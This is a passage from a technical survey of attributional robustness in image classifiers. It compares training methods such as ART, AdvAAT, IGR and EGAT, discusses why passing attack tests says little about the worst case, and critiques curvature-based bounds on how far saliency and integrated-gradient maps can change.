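Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, started from the observation that in models with robust predictions, the saliency map tends to look like the image. Their method, ART, encourages this resemblance. They justify it with the triangle inequality:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le 2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon$$

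If the map stays close to the image throughout the neighbourhood, and the image itself barely changes, then the map can't change much either. The inequality is correct, but ART minimises something else:

$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big(d(g^{y},x)-d(g^{i^*},x)\big)\Big),\qquad d(u,v)=1-\cos(u,v)$$

Here $g^{y}$ is the saliency map for the correct class and $g^{i^*}$ is the map for the highest-scoring wrong class. The loss pulls $g^{y}$ toward the image and pushes $g^{i^*}$ away from it. It does not depend on the maps' lengths, and it can be small just because $g^{i^*}$ is far from the image. One could restate the inequality for unit vectors, but two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so it would be useful only where the cosine between map and image stays above 0.5 throughout the neighbourhood. ART searches for the worst point of that neighbourhood with three gradient steps.

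On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ART raised the mean top-k overlap of IG under attack from 40.25 to 92.90 per cent but reduced accuracy from 95.26 to 89.84 per cent. Adversarial training raised the overlap to 69.00 per cent. ART protected other attribution methods on the same model less well, with an overlap of 76.07 per cent for the saliency map and 48.31 per cent for GradSHAP, a gradient-based method related to IG. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ART barely improved the overlap, from 60.43 to 61.37 per cent, and adversarial training reduced it to 39.67 per cent.

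Singh and colleagues also reported a much higher overlap for ART than for IG-SUM-NORM on Flower, 79.84 against 66.33 per cent, but ART used a different and much larger architecture. Ordinary training already gave 38.22 per cent on that larger network, compared with 8.12 on the smaller one. Plain adversarial training, which has no attribution term, gave 80.84 per cent on the larger network, one point higher than ART.

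Another problem with using the image as a template is that black pixels add nothing to the product of map and image, as with input×gradient. Ivankay and colleagues trained an alignment model on MNIST, where most of each image is black, and measured an overlap of only 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ordinary training.

Their own method, AdvAAT, compares the two attributions with each other and leaves the image out of it:

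$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big\{\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1-r\big(g(x),g(x+\delta)\big)}{2}\Big\}$$

The attribution $g$ is IG, and $r$ is Pearson's correlation (the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean), which stands in for rank correlation. On MNIST, AdvAAT raised the overlap from 0.43 to 0.77 and Kendall's $\tau$ from 0.10 to 0.73, while accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 89.9 to 72.2 per cent.

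A variant called AAT keeps the penalty but computes the classification loss on clean images only. On MNIST, an attack on the attribution left much of the map in place, with an overlap of 0.76, almost the same as for AdvAAT. However, accuracy under an attack on the predictions was 0.0 per cent. This is the opposite of the sine example, where the class was certain but the explanation was unstable.

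Ivankay and colleagues also found that the scores depend on details largely unrelated to the defence. They trained the same network on MNIST from different random starting weights. With adversarial training, accuracy stayed around 99 per cent, but Kendall's $\tau$ for the saliency map under attack was 0.01 with one kind of starting weights and 0.45 with another. The attack's softplus setting also changed the measured overlap considerably, because extreme values leave the attack with no gradient to follow.

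Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argued that changes to different pixels should not all count the same. Let $A_i$ be the original IG score of pixel $i$ and $\Delta_i$ its change. Their weighted penalty is

$$L_{\text{WACR}}=\sum_{i\in P_1}|\Delta_i|+\sum_{i\in P_2}|A_i\,\Delta_i|$$

where $P_1$ contains the pixels whose score moves against its original sign and $P_2$ those whose score moves further in the same direction. A change that strengthens an existing score does less harm, in their view, unless the score was already high. This seems to undercut their aim of keeping the ranking. A pixel that climbs from 0.01 to 1.01 costs 0.01, exactly as much as one that goes from 1 to 1.01, though the first may have jumped from the bottom of the ranking to the top. (They also treat IG between the two images as equal to the difference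 between their ordinary IG maps, which fails in the $x_1x_2$ example.)

A second regulariser concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels and spreads the runner-up's map evenly over the image. With both regularisers, the overlap on MNIST was 81.00 per cent, compared with 72.45 for IG-SUM-NORM, and Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.3494, compared with 0.3111. Overlap on Flower and GTSRB rose by about three percentage points. Sarkar and colleagues call their scores medians, but the IG-SUM-NORM figures beside them are identical to those the 2019 paper presents as averages, so it is unclear whether the scores are comparable.

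The regulariser IGR, by Wang and Kong, penalises the angle between the two IG maps:

$$1-\cos\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)$$

The penalty is supported by their theorem that cosine similarity and Kendall's $\tau$ rise together on average for vectors made from one another by swapping two entries or shrinking one. This relationship can fail for individual maps. If the original is $(4,3,2,1)$, then $(100,3,2,1)$ has a cosine of 0.76 and a $\tau$ of 1, while $(4,2,3,1)$ has a cosine of 0.97 and a $\tau$ of 0.67. The penalty would be smaller for $(4,2,3,1)$, even though its ranking is worse.

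*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) went after the cause of the change, which is curvature. For a smooth function and a small perturbation,

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the saliency map and $H(x)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A large Hessian lets a small perturbation produce a large change in the map. The paper's method, Smooth Surface Regularization, trains the model to have a smoother surface. It was more efficient than both adversarial training and IG-NORM and worked on ReLU networks. The paper also found SmoothGrad more robust than the saliency map and IG, both in theory and in experiments, which suggests that some stability is available without retraining anything.

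### Training methods from 2026

Recent work has tried to get the same stability with less computation, or to combine it with other goals. In May 2026, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, dropped the penalty and the inner search and instead trained with a larger learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Large updates move the weights out of narrow valleys of the loss, so training tends to settle in flatter regions. A network whose loss changes slowly with its weights often also changes slowly with its input, because the first layer multiplies the two together.

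Their main proposition makes this link precise. For learning rates $\eta_1<\eta_2$ with resulting weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{\max}(H_x(\theta_2))\big]\lesssim\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{\max}(H_x(\theta_1))\big]$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, roughly the curvature in the most curved direction. The proof assumes a smooth loss and training that has almost converged, along with a condition on how a certain ratio of activations, weights and gradients varies with the learning rate. The result says that one average is no larger than another, up to approximation. It puts no number on either side and doesn't apply to any particular network or image, so it is not a bound of the kind a user needs.

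The main experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Mehrpanah and colleagues scaled each attribution map to length 1 and searched for the perturbation that moved it furthest, subtracting a penalty from the score if the model's output also changed. A score of 0 means no change, and the maximum is about 2.

| Training (ResNet50) | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
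| larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| smoother activation swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The larger learning rate matched the explicit penalty with about a quarter of the computation, and accuracy improved instead of falling. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy rose from 67 to 73 per cent. The last row of the table shows that the most stable explanations came from a network that no longer worked, since its accuracy of ten per cent is what guessing achieves with ten classes.

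Individual scores also varied around the averages. The reported spread around the 0.10 is ±0.2, and since the score can't fall below zero, some values must have been well above the mean. The search may also have missed larger changes. It attacks the gradient of the log-probability, which has a non-zero second derivative even in a ReLU network, so it doesn't need a softplus stand-in. But inside each linear piece that derivative comes entirely from the final softmax, so it gives the search no information about the jumps in the gradient where the pieces meet.

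The benefit did not extend to explanations that use a transformer's attention weights, which show how much each patch of the image draws on the others. Softmax normalisation forces these weights to add up to 1. Larger learning rates concentrate them on fewer patches, and concentrated weights can change more under attack. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised alternative restored the benefit, but the effect depended heavily on the choice of activation function, and the change makes existing pretrained model weights unusable. All the networks were trained from scratch on fairly small data sets.

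Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, keep adversarial training and add a blur inside the network. After an early layer has turned the image into a stack of feature maps $A$, their block computes

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

where $G_\sigma$ is a fixed Gaussian blur and the convolution is a learned mixture of the blurred maps. The blur removes fine fluctuations that would otherwise show up in the gradient. The original $A$ stays in the sum so that detail is not lost.

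They wanted to repair a side effect of adversarial training. It made saliency maps sparser and more stable under random noise, but it worsened relative output stability, the measure from Agarwal and colleagues that compares the change in a map with the change in the model's output. Lower values are better:

| Saliency map | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
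| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The blur recovered more than half of the loss on two data sets and almost none on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training remained the best on all three, and it was far more accurate on Imagenette, at 96.3 per cent against 70.8 for adversarial training and 66.6 with the blur. In a study with 65 graduate students, the blurred models' maps earned an average trust rating of 3.14 out of 5, against 3.08 for adversarial training and 2.02 for ordinary training. These ratings don't measure how far an attacker can move the maps, and none of the tests included an attack on the attribution.

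Bhusal and colleagues do prove a bound, but only for a one-layer model $f(x)=h(w^\top x)$:

$$\|g(x')-g(x)\|\le\Big(\sup_z|h''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

The bound holds for every input and perturbation, and anyone who knows $h$ and $w$ can compute it. But the saliency map of such a model is always a multiple of $w$, so the order of the features never changes when $h$ is increasing. The bound therefore covers a case in which the most worrying kind of attack, one that reorders the features, is already impossible. The proof does not extend to the deep networks in the experiments.

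*Explanation-guided adversarial training*, or EGAT, has a broader aim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, want the heat map to be stable and also to fall on the object. They use Grad-CAM, written $\Phi$, and one part of their loss compares a clean image with an attacked one:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{\text{adv}})\big)+\lambda_4\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{\text{adv}})\|_2$$

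The first term measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and the second measures how much the heat map changes. However, the search that produces $x^{\text{adv}}$ maximises the classification loss, not the change in the heat map. The model therefore learns to keep its explanation stable on images designed to change its prediction, but perturbations that target the explanation may be quite different.

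Another term trains the heat map to resemble a guide showing where the object is. Human annotations are expensive, so EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image as the guide. This treats bright areas as important, a problem similar to the one ART has with dark pixels. When Chen and colleagues used human-made guides instead, accuracy on one unfamiliar set of photographs rose from 46.59 to 56.80 per cent.

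They tested a ResNet-50 on two collections, VLCS (everyday photographs from four sources) and Terra Incognita (wildlife pictures from four camera locations). Under an attack on predictions, accuracy on the Caltech101 part of VLCS was 98.23 per cent, compared with 77.43 for the best competing method. On the LabelMe part, it was 55.66 compared with 7.31. The explanation term contributed little to this accuracy, since removing the guide left LabelMe accuracy unchanged and lowered Caltech101 accuracy by less than a percentage point. To evaluate the explanations, they measured how much the prediction depends on the highlighted region. They did not report how much the heat maps changed under attack, apart from three example images.

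EGAT comes with a theorem as well. With high probability, the average adversarial loss on new data exceeds the average on the $n$ training images by at most a term of order

$$\frac{(\kappa_f+\kappa_\Phi)\sqrt d+\log(1/p)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $p$ is the probability of failure and $d$ the number of input features. The constants $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_\Phi$ limit how fast the output and the explanation can change with the input. This is a statement about averages, so a few images with wildly unstable explanations would not contradict it. It also assumes the very thing that a guarantee for a single image would have to establish, since $\kappa_\Phi$ is a Lipschitz constant of the explanation. Chen and colleagues do not compute it, and for the saliency map of a ReLU network, with its jumps between linear pieces, no finite value exists in general.

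## Why passing attack tests leaves the worst case unknown

Researchers judged most of these training methods by attacking the finished models and averaging the results. The reported scores guarantee nothing about a particular image, for five reasons. First, the search for harmful perturbations can miss the worst one. Second, training lowers the penalty only on average and leaves much of it in place. Third, the penalty measures something other than the change in the map that a reader sees. Fourth, stability shown for one attribution method by one measure may not hold for another method or measure. Fifth, the published score is an average.

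### A search that stops short

The sine example, with margin $m(x)=1+0.5\,x_2+\sin(100\,x_1)/100$, shows how the local search used in training can miss the true maximum. Moving from the origin to $x_1$ changes the saliency map by $1-\cos(100\,x_1)$, which peaks at 2 when $x_1\approx0.031$. Suppose a search starts at 0.005 and takes steps of 0.02. It moves to 0.025, then past the peak to 0.045, and then alternates between these two points. It returns a change of 1.80 or 1.21, depending on when it stops. If it had started at the original input, it would not have moved, because the slope of the change is zero there. A smaller step would fix this example, but with thousands of pixels and many separate peaks, no choice of step size ensures that the search ends on the highest one.

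The IGR method is further from the maximum. Wang and Kong define its worst perturbation as the one that rotates the IG map by the largest angle, but to save time they reuse images from an attack on the prediction. Those perturbations raise the classification loss, but in a deep network they may leave the map mostly unchanged.

### An average that stays above zero

Training lowers the sum of the penalties over all images, so a low average can hide a few very unstable ones.

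In 2019, even the averages were not low. On MNIST, the attribution term of IG-NORM was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, and *Robust Attribution Regularization* gives the usual range as "tens to hundreds" in its closing discussion.

If the search were perfect, a penalty of exactly zero would guarantee that the loss is constant throughout the neighbourhood, because the entries of IG between $x$ and $x'$ add up to the change in the loss. The gradient of the loss would then be zero everywhere inside the neighbourhood. The saliency map of the raw class score could still change, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the loss unchanged. The guarantee would also cover only the training images. A penalty of 10 or 20 is too far from zero to support even this limited guarantee.

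A low classification loss does not limit how far an explanation can change either, for the same reason that a secure prediction does not. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding a sine wave of very small amplitude and very high frequency to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient by any amount.

### A penalty on something else

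Later papers often describe IG-NORM as penalising the distance between two attribution maps. Wang and Kong (2022) write its objective as $\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_p$, and *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a search for points that maximise the distance between gradients. The actual formula contains only one attribution, of the change in loss between the original and perturbed images. The earlier example $f(x)=x_1x_2$ showed that this can differ from the change in a map computed from a fixed baseline.

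In the sine example, the two agree if one applies them to the margin, but a small penalty still allows a large change in the explanation. With the baseline at $(0,0)$, IG is

$$g(x)=\Big(\frac{\sin(100\,x_1)}{100},\;0.5\,x_2\Big)$$

Fix $x_2$ at 0.02 and increase $x_1$ from $\pi/200$ to $3\pi/200$, a distance of 0.031:

| $x_1$ | Margin | IG from (0, 0) | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/200 | 1.02 | (0.01, 0.01) | (0, 0.5) |
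| π/100 | 1.01 | (0, 0.01) | (−1, 0.5) |
| 3π/200 | 1.00 | (−0.01, 0.01) | (0, 0.5) |

In the first row, both features contribute equally to the winning class. In the last row, the first feature counts against the class as strongly as the second counts for it. The IG map has turned by 90 degrees, so its cosine similarity with the original is 0. Yet the Euclidean distance between the two maps is only 0.02, because the scores are small.

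IG-NORM's penalty would be even smaller, because it uses the loss. With two classes and a softmax, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.308 at a margin of 1.02 and 0.313 at a margin of 1.00. The penalty for this perturbation is therefore about 0.005, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.31, so removing it would lower the training objective only slightly.

The mismatch grows as the model becomes more confident. If we replace the 1 at the start of the margin with a 10, the IG maps stay exactly the same, since a constant has no gradient, and the quarter turn remains. But the loss becomes almost flat, and the penalty falls below one millionth. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* reports a related effect in real networks, where the loss and its gradient are both close to zero on confident examples, so random noise from training can easily dominate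 the gradient.

A penalty on the angle, as in IGR, would be at full strength here, since $1-\cos 90°=1$. Its known weakness is that a small angle can hide a changed ranking, and this is worst for maps with nearly equal entries. If a map changes from $(1.00, 1.01, 1.02)$ to $(1.02, 1.01, 1.00)$, Kendall's $\tau$ is −1, but the cosine is above 0.999 and the penalty almost vanishes. Wang and Kong object to the Pearson correlation used in AdvAAT because it is unstable for such maps, where a slight change can move it from 1 to −1. The correlation does fall to −1 in this example, which is the right value if the ranking is what matters.

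### One method and one measure at a time

The same table shows that a stable IG map is no evidence of a stable saliency map, or the other way round. The saliency map is identical in the first and last rows, although IG turns by 90 degrees. Between $(0,\,0.02)$ and $(\pi/100,\,0.02)$, IG stays at $(0,\,0.01)$ while the first entry of the saliency map goes from 1 to −1. On trained networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that gains in the stability of gradient-based maps often did not carry over to attention-based ones.

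The measure matters as much as the method. Wang and Kong (2023) attacked the IG maps of six MNIST models with IFIA, changing each pixel by up to 0.05. TRADES, in the last two rows, is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability of predictions.

| Training | Kendall's τ | Euclidean change | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 0.18 | 0.35 | 15.4° |
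| IG-NORM | 0.16 | 0.68 | 16.5° |
| AdvAAT | 0.38 | 1.63 | 11.3° |
| ART | 0.14 | 1.42 | 12.8° |
| TRADES | 0.21 | 1.18 | 16.0° |
| TRADES with IGR | 0.45 | 1.30 | 17.6° |

A different model did best on each measure. TRADES with IGR had the best rank correlation, plain adversarial training had the smallest Euclidean change, and AdvAAT had the smallest angle but the largest Euclidean change. TRADES with IGR also had the largest angle, which is odd because IGR penalises the angle to protect the ranking.

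Ranking measures can also exaggerate how much an attack changes an explanation. Kiourti and colleagues mention the concern that these measures penalise some changes unfairly. For instance, if a bright patch in a heat map shifts by two pixels, the top-k overlap can fall sharply even though a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

### Averages in the reported score

Let $D_{ij}$ be the change that run $j$ of an attack finds on test image $i$, and let $T^*(x_i)$ be that image's worst-case deviation. With $n$ images and $r$ runs on each,

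$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac1r\sum_j D_{ij}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_j D_{ij}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i T^*(x_i)\;\le\;\max_i T^*(x_i)$$

Every inequality points the wrong way for a guarantee. A small number on the left is compatible with any number on the right.

The expression on the far left is the kind Wang and Kong reported in 2023. They attacked each image 20 times, averaged the 20 distances, and then averaged over the data set. A real attacker would use the run with the largest distance. If one run changes the map by 2 and the other nineteen change it by 0.1, the mean is 0.195. *Robust Attribution Regularization* was stricter, since it kept the lowest rank correlation out of three runs before averaging over images. Reporting the maximum over runs closes the first gap and needs no further attacks. Closing the second would take a perfect search. The image a user cares about is also usually not among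 the $n$ test images.

Some measures are averages by design. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index. They apply small random changes, such as input noise, redundant features or an updated version of the model, and compute the average change $\Delta$ in the explanation. The index is

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

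so 1 means a perfectly stable explanation. As with OSR, a rare but large change barely affects the score. Sengupta and colleagues say plainly that they want to capture typical behaviour rather than adversarial robustness, and for sensor noise or routine retraining that is a sensible aim. They also give a bound for the worst case, in which the explanation changes by at most $C\varepsilon$. But they assume that a suitable constant $C$ exists, and a user would need its value for the particular model and input.

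### What 200,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose someone runs $N$ attacks and none of them changes the attribution by more than a certain limit. If every attack independently had a probability $p$ of exceeding the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

Twenty attacks on each of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set would make $N=200{,}000$ trials. For that $N$, $p$ is about 0.000015, so with 95 per cent confidence, this attack exceeds the limit in fewer than 1.5 of every 100,000 trials.

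The 20 runs on one image would not be independent, though, because some images are easier to attack than others. The runs may well all succeed or all fail. If that happened on every image, there would in effect be only 10,000 trials, and the limit on the failure rate would rise to 3 in 10,000.

Trials that flip the predicted class don't count either, if the guarantee is meant to cover only perturbations that keep it. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85 per cent. At that rate, only 30,000 of 200,000 trials would be usable, and the limit would be 1 in 10,000 even if all of those were independent.

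These corrections are minor compared with the fact that $p$ depends on the attack. In the sine example, an attack that stays within 0.004 of the origin could run ten million times without finding a change above 0.08, although the worst case is 2.

Random trials are particularly weak tests in high dimensions. A random control like that of Ghorbani and colleagues moves each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image up or down, so any particular combination of moves has a probability of $2^{-3072}$, or about 1 in $10^{925}$. No feasible number of random draws is likely to find it, but an attack that follows the gradient might reach it in a few steps. The failure rate of random attacks therefore doesn't measure how well a defence resists an attacker who searches for the worst case.

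The same applies to the "over 10 million attacks" that Wang and Kong offer in support of their 2023 bound. The formula would put the failure rate below 3 in 10 million if ten million independent trials produced no failures, but these trials reuse the same test images for many models and settings. They also come from two kinds of attack, so they are good evidence about those two kinds.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

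Defences of predictions have repeatedly passed fixed tests and later failed. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke a series of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Many of the defences had only made the gradient useless to the standard attack. The harmful perturbations still existed, and an attacker could reach them by estimating the direction in which to change the input some other way. Wicker and colleagues cite this work as a reason to distrust defences that train against known attacks on explanations.

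The problem has persisted. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested one such defence on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, succeeded on at most 52 per cent of the images, but an adaptive attack that used known techniques more carefully succeeded on more than 85 per cent.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same mistake in research on protecting training data from attackers who try to reconstruct it from a model. There too, researchers developed defences that change the gradients the attack depends on, but kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings. Some defences seemed to escape a known trade-off between privacy and robustness, but they fitted the trend much better once the attack was adapted to each defence.

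Attribution-robust training can have the same problem. It rewards the network for reducing the change that the search finds. The network can do this by producing stable maps or by having gradients that keep the search from finding larger changes, and a test that uses a similar search gives both the same good score. Test results are already known to be sensitive, since the softplus setting alone can change the measured overlap considerably.

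IG-NORM, AdvAAT and IGR may be about as stable as their scores suggest, but the scores alone cannot show whether a better attack would succeed against them.

### The claim that no earlier defence had a bound

Wang and Kong wrote in 2023 that earlier training methods do not guarantee protection against every allowed perturbation. This is true of defences that train against a search, for the reasons above. Their preceding sentence, that none of these methods "defines a quantitative measurement to the attribution changes after perturbation", is too strong if taken literally. The earlier papers measured the changes in detail, with rank correlations and top-k overlaps, and the objective of Ivankay and colleagues contains the maximum that Wang and Kong set out to bound, apart from the label constraint.

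Wang and Kong also say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first attempt at an upper bound on attribution differences. That claim does not hold beyond training defences. In December 2022, Wicker and colleagues had already presented a method that encloses every input gradient an attacker could produce within a given neighbourhood. Kumar and Goldstein had applied randomized smoothing, which averages a function over random noise, to a class of outputs that includes attributions.

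Wang and Kong mention the latter in their 2024 follow-up, *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, but dismiss the resulting bound as too loose to be meaningful. That may be fair, but even a loose bound limits how far an attribution can change. They also call their own 2023 method approximate, say that it relies on a strict assumption of local linearity, and conclude that it does not generalise to modern networks. They then claim that the follow-up is the first work with a theoretical guarantee for attribution robustness, although Wicker and colleagues had published one about a year and a half earlier.

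### What attack tests are good for

People who rely on attack tests can reasonably reply that the tests run on networks for which a proof would be too slow or too loose, and that choosing between two models does not require an absolute bound on either. Mehrpanah and colleagues, for example, used a single search to compare seven ways of training a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and gave methods the same rank where the differences were not statistically significant. The 2023 bound, by contrast, requires a matrix of second derivatives, which Wang and Kong themselves call intractable for larger images on modern networks.

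Standard advice also still favours measurement. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey recommend that every attribution study report at least one measure of stability, and they suggest a maximum sensitivity, an empirical Lipschitz constant or a variance. Their ten-item checklist does not include a proved limit on how far an explanation can change.

The argument from scale is strong, but the argument from computation is weaker than it looks. Mehrpanah and colleagues say attack tests take a lot of computation because they also often need second derivatives. The interval method of Wicker and colleagues takes about as much computation as four forward passes through the network, far less than an attack with hundreds of steps. The resulting bound may still be too loose to be useful.

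Comparisons between models are also reliable only if the search works about equally well on each one. Suppose the largest possible change is 1.0 for one model and 0.7 for another, but the search finds changes of only 0.1 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The first model then looks more robust, although its worst case is larger. This can happen even with identical search settings, because one kind of training may leave gradients that are harder to follow. A comparison is more convincing if the models rank in the same order under several different attacks, including some designed for each model.

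A successful attack needs no such conditions. The change it finds is enough to reject a model and to disprove any claimed upper bound smaller than that change.

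## Bounds estimated from curvature at the input

Failed attacks put no limit on the worst case, so in 2023 Wang and Kong tried to calculate one. They measure how fast the attribution changes at the input and multiply that rate by the size of the perturbation. This requires no search, gives a separate estimate for each image, and covers perturbations in every direction. But it assumes that the attribution changes at the same rate throughout the neighbourhood.

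### The largest stretch

Let $H$ be the gradient of the attribution, a $d\times d$ matrix whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which score $j$ changes as feature $i$ changes. For the saliency map, $H$ is the Hessian. If the attribution is exactly linear within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=H^\top\delta,\qquad \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2^2=\delta^\top P\,\delta,\qquad P=HH^\top$$

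A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The largest stretch is its largest singular value, $\xi_{\max}$, so

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

A step of length $\varepsilon$ in either direction along $v_{\max}$, the most stretched direction, reaches this value, so under the assumption the formula gives the exact worst-case deviation for the $\ell_2$ norm. For example, suppose the first score changes at rate 2 with the first feature and the second score changes at rate 1 with the second feature. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.1 can then change the attribution by at most 0.2, and it reaches this maximum when it moves only the first feature.

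Like the attackers, Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus to get a usable second derivative. Their number therefore describes the smoothed network.

### Perturbations that move every pixel

An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every feature move by $\varepsilon$ independently. Finding the exact maximum of $\delta^\top P\delta$ over such a box is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier. One way round it is to enclose the box in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, which gives the bound $\sqrt d\,\xi_{\max}\varepsilon$. Wang and Kong prefer a formula that uses the entries of $P$:

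$$\delta^\top P\delta=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j\le\varepsilon^2\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|\quad\Rightarrow\quad\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|}$$

In the two-feature example, $P$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.28 using the ball and 0.22 using the entries of $P$. The exact maximum is also 0.22.

Wang and Kong also state that every corner of the box, $(\pm\varepsilon,\dots,\pm\varepsilon)$, reaches this bound, but their proof covers only the inequality. The stronger claim fails for

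$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which arises when the first score equals $x_1+x_2$ and the second is constant. The corner $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ changes the attribution by $2\varepsilon$, as the formula predicts, but the corner $(\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ does not change it at all. With three features it can happen that no corner reaches the bound. If $P$ has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, the formula gives $3.46\,\varepsilon$ and the true maximum is $2.83\,\varepsilon$. The supposedly looser $\sqrt d$ bound gives $3\,\varepsilon$ here, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

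Wang and Kong expect their formula to be the tighter one because $P$ is nearly diagonal for IG. Their heat maps of $P$ on three data sets support this, but their mathematical argument for it is weaker. They say that the second derivative of softplus tends to zero as its parameter $\beta$ grows. That is true everywhere except at zero, where the second derivative is $\beta/4$ and grows without limit.

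### Why keeping the label does not lower the bound

One might expect a smaller bound once perturbations that change the predicted class are excluded. Wang and Kong argue that the $\ell_2$ bound stays the same, at least for methods such as IG whose scores add up to the class score. If those scores are linear near $x$, the class scores are linear too, and the runner-up class $y'$ stays behind as long as

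$$M^\top\delta<b,\qquad b=f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)>0$$

where $M$ is the rate at which the runner-up catches up. Suppose the worst perturbation $\varepsilon v_{\max}$ breaks this condition, so that $M^\top(\varepsilon v_{\max})\ge b$. For the opposite perturbation the left-hand side is then at most $-b$, which satisfies the condition easily. Both perturbations change the attribution by the same amount, so at least one worst case always survives.

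The argument covers only the runner-up class. With three or more classes, one perturbation may flip the label to a second class and the opposite perturbation may flip it to a third, and then the true maximum is below $\xi_{\max}\varepsilon$. For the $\ell_\infty$ box, Wang and Kong assume that at least one corner keeps the label, but the four corners of a square can each belong to a different rival class while its centre keeps the original label. These cases can make the formulas too high but not too low, because requiring the label to stay the same can only reduce the maximum.

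By the same reasoning, the linearity assumption is a strong one for IG. If every IG score were exactly linear near $x$, their sum would be too, so the class score would be linear and the saliency map could not change at all. But on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES and IGR, attacks of $\ell_2$ size 0.1 changed the saliency map by 0.09 on average, so IG can be at best approximately linear.

### From distances to angles

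A bound $T$ on Euclidean distance also limits the angle, provided that $T$ is smaller than the length of the original attribution. Picture the attribution as an arrow. The tip of the perturbed arrow lies in a ball of radius $T$ around the original tip, and the largest possible angle $\theta$ belongs to the arrow that just touches the edge of that ball:

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{T}{\|g(x)\|_2},\qquad 1-\cos\theta\le1-\sqrt{1-\frac{T^2}{\|g(x)\|_2^2}}$$

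If $T$ exceeds the length of the arrow, the ball contains the origin and the perturbed arrow can point anywhere.

Wang and Kong also solve for the largest safe perturbation. For a tolerance $\omega$ in Euclidean distance it is $\omega/\xi_{\max}$. Their version for cosine distance contains a slip, because they forget to square $\xi_{\max}\varepsilon$. The correct result is

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\|g(x)\|_2}{\xi_{\max}}\sqrt{1-(1-\omega)^2}$$

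The mistake can make the formula allow perturbations that are too large. The paper reports an average length of 3.47 for IG maps on CIFAR-10. For a map of that length and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula's limit is about 1.5 times too large.

### Ten million attacks

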